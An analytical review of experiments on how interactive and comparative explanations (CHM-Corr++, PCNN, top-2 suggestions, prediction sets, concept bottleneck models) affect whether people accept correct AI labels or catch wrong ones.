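The two cases look alike to somebody who doesn't know these birds. In both, the prediction changes from one plausible species to a similar one, and the software shows matching pictures to support the new answer. The user could tell which answer to trust by knowing which marks separate the two species, but somebody who knew that would hardly need the tool.

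The third case is a Chipping Sparrow, which CHM-Corr first labels "Baird Sparrow". As the user tries different patches, the label changes to "Clay-colored Sparrow", then "Vesper Sparrow", then "Savannah Sparrow", but never to "Chipping Sparrow". Nguyen and colleagues point out that this can happen when none of the 50 candidates is a Chipping Sparrow.

A few pictures of the right species among the candidates may not be enough either. If three of the 50 are Chipping Sparrows, at most three of the top 20 can be, so the species wins only if the other 17 are scattered over many species.

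The researchers think a run of wrong labels like this leaves users unable to decide. But users can reject "Baird Sparrow" without knowing the bird's true name, and a classifier that gives four answers in a row inspires little confidence in the first. Even so, users accepted the original label in 37.89% of cases where the label changed but never became correct.

### How many selections a person can try

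A 7-by-7 grid allows 2⁴⁹ selections, or about 563 trillion, and the average user tried fewer than two. What users learned about the model depended heavily on which patches they thought to try.

People have trouble with far fewer options than that. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people mock-ups of several kinds of explanation for a bird classifier. The participants ranged from novices to experts in both machine learning and birds. In one kind of explanation, six menus with two options each let them edit parts of the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, and watch the label and the explanation change. The menus allowed 64 possible birds.

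Twenty participants found this useful for understanding how the model reasoned, and six used it to clear up something they had misread in the static version. But 12 found it overwhelming, and 11 struggled to work out which edit had caused which change. In 61 of 72 trials, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend making the tool enforce this approach and limiting the number of options. They didn't measure whether anyone became better at judging labels.

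They also warn that users might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believed. This is a conjecture, but it would matter a great deal for steering. A user who suspects that the Rufous Hummingbird is really an Anna's could try patch after patch until the classifier predicts Anna's, and then take that prediction as confirmation.

Users would often see a correct label change by chance alone. If each new selection had a 14% chance of changing a correct label, independently of the others, two selections would produce at least one change 26% of the time, which is about what happened in the experiment. Five selections would do so 53% of the time. Real selections aren't independent, but a user who probes for longer will still see more correct labels change.

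### Were the birds too easy to see?

One of the two explanations Nguyen and colleagues suggest for their null result is that the model's attention was already good enough, because most birds in CUB-200 are well centred and clearly visible. They expect CHM-Corr++ to be more useful for complex scenes in which a model has difficulty finding the right part of the picture.

The 2022 study gives some support to the claim about birds. The software's own patches led to more correct labels than patches on the body parts that identification guides recommend. Nguyen and colleagues found the same result with a network trained only on everyday photographs, which was much worse at identifying birds and so left more room for better patches to help. With that network, 53.65% of labels were correct using the automatic patches, compared with 49.63% using the body-part patches.

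On the other hand, in some of the 2024 decisions, users steered the classifier from a wrong label to the right one by changing its attention, so the original attention wasn't always as good as it could be.

The prediction about complex scenes is more doubtful. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, had already tried steering on everyday scenes. Their system answered questions such as "What are the girls skating inside of?" about photographs. Ninety people, in six groups of 15, predicted whether it would answer correctly.

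One group saw no explanation and another saw a static map of the system's attention. A third group saw the same kind of map, made a prediction, and found out whether the system was right. They then drew a new map by hand. The system multiplied its image features by this map, which strengthened the highlighted areas and weakened the rest, and gave a new answer. Participants tried to correct the first answer if it had been wrong and to change it if it had been right.

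Explanations in general helped people predict the system's failures. But the group that could redraw the map was less accurate on average than the other groups with explanations, and more confident in its predictions. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of redrawing might work better than one, and that participants could change only how the system used the picture, not how it used the question.

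This counts against the idea that complex scenes are enough to make steering useful, but not conclusively, because the group was small and people redrew the map after making their main prediction and seeing the answer. Redrawing could teach them about the system in general but couldn't help them with that picture, whereas CHM-Corr++ users steer before deciding.

Attention maps can also mislead people about scenes. In a similar task, *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) found that people correctly predicted whether a system would be right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% of the time with them. Participants tended to expect the system to be right when the map highlighted a relevant part of the picture. If people use the same rule when they steer the system's attention, it can't help them, because they will have highlighted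 the relevant part themselves whether the label is right or wrong.

A classifier does look in the wrong place in some pictures. *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that recognises boats by waves or the coastline, because every boat in its training data was on a river or the sea. Another network identifies horses partly by the people often pictured with them, and a third detects lipstick from the area around the eyes, since people who wear lipstick often wear other make-up too.

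He and colleagues let users retrain such networks by left-clicking where the network should look and right-clicking where it shouldn't.

Misplaced attention is a good reason to retrain a network, but its label may still be correct. Suppose the network labels a boat on a lake "boat" because of the water. If the user restricts the network's attention to the hull, the label may change to "shoe". The user has found a real flaw, but would be wrong to reject the original label. Complex scenes would give users more opportunities both to improve a model's attention and to reject correct labels for what seems like a good reason.

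### Was the classifier too weak?

Nguyen and colleagues' other explanation concerns the classifier. CHM-Corr++ helped most when steering produced the right label, but for many birds, such as the Chipping Sparrow, the classifier could never produce it. A better classifier would presumably reach the right label more often.

Their own figures let us estimate how much that could have helped. Imagine that whenever the original label was wrong, steering had always revealed the right one, and that users had then rejected the original at the observed rate of 65.43%. If they had gone on accepting right labels at the same rate as before, overall accuracy would have been

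(86.79% + 65.43%) / 2 ≈ 76.1%.

That is only 2.5 points higher than the 73.57% participants achieved, and 3.4 points higher than the score with the static explanation. Like any estimate based on the outcome table, it may be off because the birds that users got the classifier to label correctly may differ from the ones they couldn't. People might also learn to take label changes more seriously if the new label were always right. But as long as people respond as these participants did, fixing the classifier would remove only a small part of the problem, because participants who saw the correct species on the screen still accepted the wrong one more than a third of the time.

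Nguyen and colleagues mention another possibility that fits this better, which is that the explanations may lack verifiability. An explanation is verifiable if it lets the user check whether the AI's answer is correct. CHM-Corr++ shows that the label depends on the beak, but it doesn't show whether the beak in the photograph is a Cardinal's. The user has to settle that by comparing pictures, which they could also do with the static display. The additional label introduces a plausible rival, and the user then has to choose between two species they don't know.

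### Whether early mistakes make people distrust later answers

People judge the labels one after another, and someone who has just caught several mistakes may be quicker to reject the next label. If so, the order of the pictures could cause wrong rejections regardless of the tool, through what psychologists call an order effect.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested for order effects in people who corrected the region a model had highlighted. Earlier findings conflicted. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan reported in 2020 that letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it, regardless of the order of its mistakes. In a 2021 study led by Nourani, people who saw mistakes early came to distrust the system, while those who saw correct answers early relied on it too much. But participants in that study chose which items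 to inspect and couldn't correct anything.

Pesenti and colleagues showed people heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to where they thought the face was.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 photographs, and the box was correct on 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% throughout for a third.

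Accuracy, measured by how much of the face's true location the participant's final box covered, was 0.76 for the groups with rising and falling performance and 0.75 for the group with constant performance. The order of the mistakes had a small effect on agreement, measured by how much the participant's box overlapped with the model's. On difficult photographs with an incorrect box, agreement was 0.19 for people who had met most of the mistakes early and 0.24 for the other two groups. Early mistakes thus seem to have made people slightly less willing to accept later ones, which is an improvement. The groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

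The second experiment is more directly relevant to wrong rejections. Another 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs each. In the first session, the box was correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the model was being updated and gave all the groups the same second session, in which the box was correct 60% of the time.

People who had just seen a model fail on 60% of the photographs did not move more of the correct boxes in the second session, as they should have if a bad first impression caused wrong rejections. When the box was correct, their final answers covered 0.84 of the face on average, compared with 0.83 for people who had seen a much better model. The order of the sessions had no significant effect on agreement overall. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that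 a model has changed, which would limit the finding to cases in which users learn of an update.

The experiments also don't settle whether the ability to intervene by itself lowers trust, as the 2020 study had found, because every participant could move the box. Finding a face, even a blurred one, requires no special knowledge, so a person who corrects the box can usually see whether it was wrong, whereas a novice who rejects the prediction "Rufous Hummingbird" can't tell whether the prediction was wrong.

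The difficulty of the photograph affected agreement far more than the order did. In the first experiment, participants' agreement with correct boxes was 0.92 on easy photographs and 0.67 on difficult ones. In the second session of the second experiment, it was 0.94 and 0.74. People moved correct boxes mainly when they couldn't see the face clearly, so a difficult photograph can lead them to wrongly reject the model's answer even when that answer never changes.

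## Showing users the competing labels

A user of CHM-Corr++ sees a rival species only if selecting different patches changes the label. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a display that shows rivals for every photograph, without any steering. Earlier displays showed up to five similar photographs, all of the predicted species. PCNN, short for probable-class nearest neighbours, also shows five, but takes one from each of the five species the classifier considers most likely.

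In one example, a classifier wrongly labels a bird "Caspian Tern". The most similar training pictures of Caspian Terns look convincing because the bird's resemblance to that species is what misled the classifier. A novice who sees only these pictures can't know that other species look much the same. PCNN also shows pictures of those other species.

### How the same pictures correct the classifier

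The software can also use these pictures. For each of the ten most likely species, it finds the training photograph most similar to the new one and passes the pair to a second network, the comparator. The comparator, trained to judge whether two photographs show the same species, returns a score between 0 and 1. The software multiplies that score by the classifier's confidence in the species, and the species with the highest product becomes the new label.

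These are the three leading species for a photograph of a Lazuli Bunting:

| Species | Classifier's confidence | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo Bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue Grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli Bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The classifier alone answers "Indigo Bunting", and re-ranking changes this to the correct species. On CUB-200, re-ranking raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%.

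### What PCNN did to people's judgments

Nguyen and colleagues tested the display with 60 lay volunteers from their own institution. Five pictures of the predicted species were shown to 33 of them, and the other 27 saw PCNN. Each person judged 30 labels from the re-ranked classifier, described in the instructions as a robot called Sam. The photographs came from a pool of 300 correct and 300 incorrect predictions.

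| What users saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pictures of the predicted species | 90.99% | 22.28% | 54.55% | 56.6% |
| One picture of each of the five likeliest species | 79.78% | 49.31% | 64.58% | 64.5% |

The overall scores differ by 10 points, but this slightly exaggerates the effect. The random draw gave the first group more wrong labels than right ones (525 of 990 were wrong), which lowers the score of people who accept nearly everything. The last column weights right and wrong labels equally, and there the gain is about 8 points.

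PCNN users caught more than twice as many mistakes as the other group, but they also rejected 20.22% of the right labels, compared with 9.01%. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, that is about 2.4 extra mistakes caught for every extra right label rejected. This ratio falls as wrong labels become rarer.

Some of this was because PCNN users were more willing to reject labels. They accepted about 65% of all labels, while the other group accepted about 84%. But PCNN users were probably also better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Their *d*′, which measures this ability separately from willingness to reject, was 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the other group. The evidence is not conclusive, because an approximate 95% interval for the difference in *d*′ runs from −0.03 to +0.51 even if we treat all 1,800 decisions as independent.

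People also reacted to PCNN in different ways. Among those who saw only the predicted species, the standard deviation in how often each person accepted correct labels was 7.73 points, about what chance would produce if everyone were equally trusting and judged about 14 correct labels each. Among PCNN users it was 14.46 points, and chance would account for only about 10. Some PCNN users apparently kept trusting the correct labels, while others rejected many of them.

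The experiment changed two things at once, because PCNN adds four pictures of rival species and removes four of the five pictures of the predicted species. A user who sees a single Indigo Bunting may reject a correct label because that bird was photographed from another angle or in different light. The comparator makes this kind of error too, since the pairs of photographs it wrongly classified as different species often differed noticeably in lighting or angle. Separating the two effects would require a third group that sees five pictures of the predicted species and four of rival species.

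No group saw only the label and Sam's confidence either, so we can't tell whether PCNN is better than showing no pictures. We can't use scores from the 2022 study for this comparison, because the mistakes here were probably harder to catch. They all came from the re-ranked classifier, so the comparator had already processed much the same pictures and failed to correct the label.

### How a rival exposes an error or discredits a right answer

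With five pictures of one species, the user is in effect deciding whether the bird looks like a Caspian Tern, and it nearly always does, whether or not the label is right. PCNN lets the user decide which of five species the bird resembles most. That is a better question when the label is wrong, because the true species is usually among the five. The original classifier, ResNet-50, ranked the right species first for 85.86% of photographs and in the top five for 97.48%, so the other four species would include the right one for about 82% of its mistakes.

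When the label is right, all four rivals are wrong, and each could mislead the user because the software picks rivals that are easy to confuse with the right label.

Suppose a novice compares the photograph with one picture of the right species and one of a look-alike, and finds the right species closer nine times out of ten. They reject the label whenever any rival looks closer. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a correct label survives *k* rivals is

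0.9ᵏ,

which is 90% for one rival and about 66% for four. Real comparisons aren't independent, and PCNN users were more trusting than this novice, since they accepted about 80% of right labels. But the calculation shows why the number of rivals matters. With only the runner-up on the screen, the user would see the right species for about 51% of ResNet-50's mistakes. Adding three more rivals raises this to 82%, but exposes every correct label to three more look-alikes. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of pictures at five to keep the display readable, and didn't test how people would respond to fewer.

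A user can also go wrong by looking only at resemblance. The classifier rates the predicted species as more likely than the others, often by a wide margin, and ignoring that rating can lower accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues re-ranked dog breeds by the comparator's score alone, the accuracy of one classifier fell from 78.75% to 75.34%. When they multiplied the score by the classifier's confidence, accuracy rose to 79.58%. A novice who rejects "Indigo Bunting" because the grosbeak looks slightly closer is also making the mistake of ignoring the classifier's confidence.

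Unlike a label change in CHM-Corr++, the presence of rival labels in PCNN doesn't indicate whether the predicted label is right, because PCNN always shows four rivals. One sample screen from the experiment gives the label "Indigo Bunting" with 100% confidence and still shows four other species beside it. Users can learn something useful only by comparing the pictures. Those who instead become cautious just because there are other possibilities will reject right and wrong labels alike.

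The researchers acknowledge that PCNN users doubted the AI more often when it was right. They warn that such a display should not lower people's confidence so much that it harms their decisions, particularly in urgent, high-stakes work.

### Two suggested answers to a difficult question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) also showed people alternatives, but in tasks without pictures. Participants answered factual questions, reading-comprehension questions about long stories, logic puzzles and advanced science questions. They also read transcripts of AI assistants at work and judged whether each assistant was behaving suspiciously.

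An approach the researchers call top-2 assistance showed participants the two most likely answers according to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, with a brief explanation of each. Participants then gave their own answer, which could be one of the two or something else. The researchers used this approach only on questions where the AI had been least confident. They reported results for 122 of these questions and compared them with answers from people who had no help.

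| | AI's answer right (46 questions) | AI's answer wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% correct | 19.3% correct |
| People with two suggestions | 60.9% correct | 24.6% correct |

The suggestions helped when the AI was right (*p* = 0.006). When the AI was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not significant (*p* = 0.213), and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of nearly 13.

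Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance. People adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the AI was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. But they were misled less often than 61.0% of the time, since 22.0% of the answers they adopted when the AI was wrong were correct. Presumably the AI's second suggestion was sometimes right when its main answer was wrong. So in these cases, people adopted a wrong suggestion about 48% of the time and a right one about 13% of the time.

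Overreliance isn't needed to explain the smaller gain on questions that the AI got wrong, either. The right answer is almost always on the screen when the AI's main answer is right, but otherwise it appears only if the second suggestion is correct, so even an ideal user would get less help when the AI is wrong. The difference between the two gains is 12.1 points, but this is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of −2 to +26.

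Xu and colleagues found 24 questions on which the majority took up a right suggestion and did better than people without help. On another 20, the majority answered incorrectly even though one of the suggestions was right. Many of these 20 concerned long texts, and the researchers think readers had formed a strong opinion before they considered the suggestions. In the puzzles and science questions, the correct answer was often the second suggestion, and people may have given too much weight to the first.

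The opposite error also occurred on 15 questions where both suggestions were wrong. People who saw the suggestions answered incorrectly, while most people without them had answered correctly. Some of these questions were tedious, such as deeply nested logical expressions, and people seem to have accepted a wrong suggestion to avoid the work.

### Why the two displays seem to push people in opposite directions

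PCNN made people less willing to go along with the AI, and top-2 assistance made them more willing. Both showed users alternative labels, and much of the difference comes from the comparison groups. The PCNN comparison group saw the AI's label with five pictures supporting it, and adding alternatives to that will tend to weaken the case for the label. People in the top-2 comparison group had no AI advice, so giving users two of the AI's answers was almost certain to bring them closer to the AI.

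The researchers also counted agreement differently. If an AI ranks "Indigo Bunting" first and "Lazuli Bunting" second, and a person decides that the bird is a Lazuli Bunting, that person has rejected the AI's label in the accept-or-reject task but adopted an AI suggestion by Xu and colleagues' count. Two people could therefore reach the same conclusion from the same information, yet one would appear sceptical and the other trusting because their answers were counted differently.

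Some of the difference may be real, because a PCNN user can compare five pictures in a few seconds, while checking an answer about a long story means going back to the text. Xu and colleagues conclude that suggestions help mainly when they make checking easier. PCNN's pictures also come without commentary, whereas each of GPT-5-mini's suggestions came with an explanation in its favour. A person who can't check either answer may choose the one with the better explanation.

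A useful test would keep the accept-or-reject task and vary only whether people see the case for one side or for both. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but generally not enough to solve problems from India's highly competitive engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that generates a long passage of reasoning before it answers. Half of the answers were right.

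| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% |

The second and third rows most closely match the PCNN experiment. Adding arguments against the answer raised correct rejections by 11.1 points and wrong rejections by 6.3 points. PCNN raised them by 27.0 and 11.2 points. In both cases, people who saw competing evidence rejected more right and wrong answers than people who saw only supporting evidence, and the increase was larger for wrong answers. So the apparent conflict with top-2 assistance may come largely from the choice of comparison group.

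People who saw both sides accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. By Palod and colleagues' own figures, summaries of the reasoning also improved both rates, by 5.6 and 3.2 points, although they write that no other explanation did. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points but barely changed rejection of wrong ones (up 0.2 points).

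The researchers also conclude that only the two-sided explanation made people better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate, at 60.4%, and their *d*′ was slightly higher (0.57, compared with 0.54 for both sides and 0.16 for the answer alone). The two groups differed mainly in how often they accepted answers. People who saw both sides rejected more of the right answers (32.3%, compared with 25.0% for the full reasoning) but caught more mistakes.

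None of these differences is well established. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a 7-point gap between two groups has a margin of error of nearly plus or minus 14 points. The researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons. The direction of the results is plausible and agrees with PCNN, but the explanations could easily rank differently in a replication.

Arguments against an answer may also be less useful to someone who already knows it. Participants who said they immediately recognised a problem judged 80.0% of the answers correctly when they saw nothing else, and 61.5% when they saw arguments for and against. These percentages come from a few dozen judgments at most. Still, a well-written objection could plausibly make a person doubt a correct judgment, and the stakes would be higher if that person were an expert.

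### When two AI advisers disagree

In PCNN, one model supplies both the label and the competing labels. A user may also get a competing answer from another AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed this in two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents built by competition entrants. For each question in the collaborative rounds, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI agents, with their confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer.

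One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team answered nitrogen, which is correct. One agent agreed, with 87% confidence, and the other answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The team kept its answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always following a randomly chosen agent would have been right 59.4% of the time. The teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of their opportunities, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7%.

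When both agents gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one agent was right. Some of this caution is reasonable, because when two advisers disagree, at least one must be wrong. A team that already has the correct answer is also right to keep it, so the drop from 82% to 45% doesn't measure how much under-reliance disagreement causes.

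When the team was wrong, one agent was right and the other repeated the team's mistake, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. PCNN users who already suspect a rival label might likewise take its appearance as support for their view, although the software lists it only as a less likely alternative.

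Agreement can mislead people in the other direction. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time, several times the overall rate of 1.7%.

The confidence scores did little to help teams choose between agents that disagreed. Teams that relied on the scores were right 52.3% of the time. The agents came from different builders and expressed confidence in different ways, so 93% from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. Explanations sometimes helped more. In one round, an agent repeated the team's guess with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80%. The players switched to the less confident agent's answer because its explanation cited the text of the question, and that answer was correct.

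These observations come from a tournament, not a controlled experiment, so differences between the questions may explain part of the pattern. The players were also experts who improved as they watched the same agents over several rounds. When the agents disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. Novices judging 30 bird labels in a single sitting have little chance to learn this way.

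### Lists that grow with the model's uncertainty

PCNN always shows four rivals, even when the classifier has hardly any doubt. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that this is too many for most photographs, because a typical photograph has only one or two serious rivals. To save time, they tried re-ranking only the species to which the classifier gave at least 1% confidence. This cut the number of species per photograph from ten to about 2.5 and lowered accuracy by just 0.08 points.

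A prediction set adjusts the number automatically. It is a list of labels that is short when the model is confident and long when it isn't, and it comes with a guarantee about how often it includes the right label. The usual method, conformal prediction, works as follows, according to *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025):

1. Take *n* pictures whose right labels are known. For each, record a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
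2. Choose α, the share of sets that may miss the right label. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
3. For a new picture, list every label for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is at most *q*.

With 99 known pictures and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. For the Lazuli Bunting in the earlier table, the set would be Indigo Bunting, Blue Grosbeak and Lazuli Bunting, so the user would see the right answer among three. For a photograph that the classifier labels "Purple Finch" with 99% confidence, the set would contain only that species.

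If new pictures come from the same source as the known ones, on average at least 90% of the sets will contain the right label. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular picture, or to short and long sets considered separately.

Showing fewer labels when the classifier is more confident could help with the accept-or-reject task. Many correct labels would appear without rivals, so fewer look-alikes would lead people to reject them. Users could also judge the classifier's confidence from the length of the list, which they can't do with PCNN because it always shows four. However, when the classifier is confidently wrong, its mistake would appear alone, and people might accept it more readily than they would with PCNN.

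How much people gain from a prediction set depends on how well they can pick the right label from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses datasets of plants and other wildlife to simulate two extreme users, an expert who always picks the right label if the set contains it and a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. Given the three-species set for the bunting, the expert would be right and the guesser would have a one-in-three chance. A longer list can only help the expert, but each additional wrong label lowers the guesser's chance of being right. Lay people looking at birds are somewhere between the two.

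A long set of labels can be replaced with a broader category, such as "bunting" for several kinds of bunting. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) compared the two kinds of output on 500 random samples per dataset, with the method's designers as judges. For images, they preferred ordinary sets when these were short, and broader categories when they were unsure or the categories were very similar. They generally found labels as vague as "object" unhelpful. This is weak evidence, because the judges were assessing their own method and recorded which output they liked, not whether it made them more accurate.

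Researchers have also collected answers from people who labelled pictures with and without a prediction set. The pictures were everyday photographs from 16 categories, with visual noise added. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) uses these answers to study when software should show the set and when it should let the person decide alone. This choice makes sense only if showing the set can sometimes do harm.

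The people in these studies chose a label and had no original prediction to accept or reject, so a wrong rejection can't occur in the strict sense. But the data include answers to the same picture with label sets of different sizes, which allows a comparison that wasn't possible in the PCNN experiment. For a picture that the model labels correctly, a researcher could count how many people choose the right label when it is shown alone and how many choose it when it is shown with one, two or three competing labels.

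## Letting users correct the concepts a model detects

A novice comparing photographs of five similar birds has to work out which marks tell them apart. A concept bottleneck model shows which marks it detects, such as a white throat, and lets the user correct its mistakes.

The model has two parts. If *x* is the photograph, the first part, *g*, turns it into a list of features, and the second part, *f*, turns that list into a label *y*:

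*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

Researchers call the features concepts. The list of concepts is the bottleneck because *f* predicts the photograph's label from that list alone. When a user changes a concept, the software runs *f* again on the edited list and shows the new label.

### A sparrow with a missed stripe

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give the example of a model that mislabels a bird because it fails to detect the bird's striped chest. Their model uses six features to distinguish Le Conte's Sparrow from the Savannah Sparrow. Each feature gets a value between −1 (certainly absent) and +1 (certainly present). The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the bird "Savannah" if the total is zero or more, and "Le Conte's" otherwise.

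The table below uses invented numbers to show how this could work for a photograph of a Savannah Sparrow. Features that suggest a Savannah have a weight of +1, and those that suggest a Le Conte's have a weight of −1.

| Feature | Weight | Detected value | Contribution | Contribution after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| White throat | +1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
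| Crested head | +1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Plain sides | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −0.4 | +0.9 |

The user sees only six boxes, blue for detected features and grey for the rest. Clicking the grey "striped chest" box sets its value to +1, and the label changes from "Le Conte's" to "Savannah". Clicking again restores the original value.

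A click always sets the feature to full certainty, so it can count for more than any feature the model detected by itself, even when the user is mistaken. If the bird were really a Le Conte's and the user mistook a shadow for a stripe, the same click would change a correct label to a wrong one.

### Corrections by software

Researchers were building models of this kind by 2009, but neural networks that go straight from picture to label soon overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They imagined a radiologist who realises that the model has misidentified an x-ray artefact as a bone spur, and corrects it to see whether the arthritis grade changes. They also trained models on the bird images in CUB-200, using 112 features. These models mislabelled between 19.9% and 24.3% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, but became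 much more accurate when the researchers corrected their features.

However, software made those corrections, not people, by replacing the model's mistakes with the true values from the dataset. Koh and colleagues had also given every bird of a species the same features, so a bird photographed from behind could still count as having a striped chest. Correcting all 112 features therefore comes close to telling the model the species.

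Studies still often simulate user corrections. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that writes a caption for a picture and then classifies the caption. Its test of human intervention used software to add the top feature of the correct class to each caption, which raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the system most often got wrong. Because the software knew the correct class, these gains are an upper bound on what users could achieve.

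Even perfect corrections can fail when the pictures differ from those the model learned from. Many newer models have a bypass that lets information from the picture reach the label without going through the named features, which helps when the list of features is incomplete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained models on a quarter of the CUB-200 features. A plain concept bottleneck model labelled 56.46% of the birds correctly, while one with a bypass labelled 74.42% correctly.

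But when the researchers added random specks to the photographs, the bypass carried distorted information even after they had corrected every feature. They call this leakage poisoning. The plain model, however, was equally accurate on clean and speckled photographs once all its features were right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model that relies less on the bypass when its feature predictions are uncertain.

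People also make mistakes when they correct features. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) simulated fallible helpers from the uncertainty that CUB-200's annotators had recorded. Handing features over to these helpers did not improve the labelling of the birds. The researchers' model learns to leave a feature to a person only when the person is more likely to be right. For one sparrow partly hidden by grass, it left five of the 112 features to a person, and the answers corrected its label for the bird.

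*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares sources of corrections on a synthetic task about robots. A model that was right 84.5% of the time reached 91.8% when it received a perfect correction to at most one feature per robot. Corrections from an "expert" source raised accuracy to 88.6%, while those from a language model lowered it to 83.9%. When the expert source corrected every uncertain feature, accuracy was only 86.0%, so more corrections aren't necessarily better if some are wrong.

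### Two experiments with 705 people

Bogani and colleagues tested whether real users benefit. They recruited people online and analysed the answers of 363 who judged emails and 342 who judged sparrows. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the AI had labelled correctly, and got no feedback on their answers.

The researchers expected the email task to be familiar but its features to be vague. Participants judged whether each email was legitimate or fraudulent. The model looked for three signs of fraud (a warning about a problem, time pressure and a request to open an attachment) and three signs of a legitimate message, such as an "operational tone". The researchers removed senders' addresses because they could have revealed the answer.

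The sparrows were unfamiliar, but their features were easier to see. Participants first saw three sample photographs of each species, and the researchers used only test photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird.

Each person worked under one of four conditions. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The AI's label only | 81% | 79% |
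| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%, so even the best groups did only slightly better than that.

For emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of AI support than with none, but the three didn't differ significantly from one another overall. Fixed concepts did help people catch the AI's mistakes. When the label was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.047). The fixed-concept group doesn't seem to have rejected more correct labels, since the overall scores imply that both groups accepted about 87% of them.

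Editing the concepts did not measurably improve people's accuracy. They answered correctly on 82% of the emails where they changed a feature and 83% of those where they didn't.

For sparrows, people with fixed or editable concepts did significantly better than people without support, and people with only the label did not. There are just two species, so anyone who chose the other one had rejected the AI's label. We can therefore separate the two kinds of error:

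| What users saw with the sparrows | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 89% | 60% |

(The figures marked "about" come from the overall scores and could be off by several points because of rounding.)

People who could edit the concepts made fewer wrong rejections than people who saw only the label, and caught slightly more mistakes. Their *d*′ was about 1.5, against about 1.2 for label-only users, so they seem to have been better at telling right labels from wrong ones. But none of the differences between the three supported groups was statistically significant.

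People who worked without support, and so didn't see the AI's label, chose the right species for only 74% of the birds that the AI had labelled correctly, significantly less than any supported group. They seem to have done better than the supported groups on the birds the AI got wrong, getting about 69% right, but those differences weren't significant.

### Did editing help, or did better participants edit?

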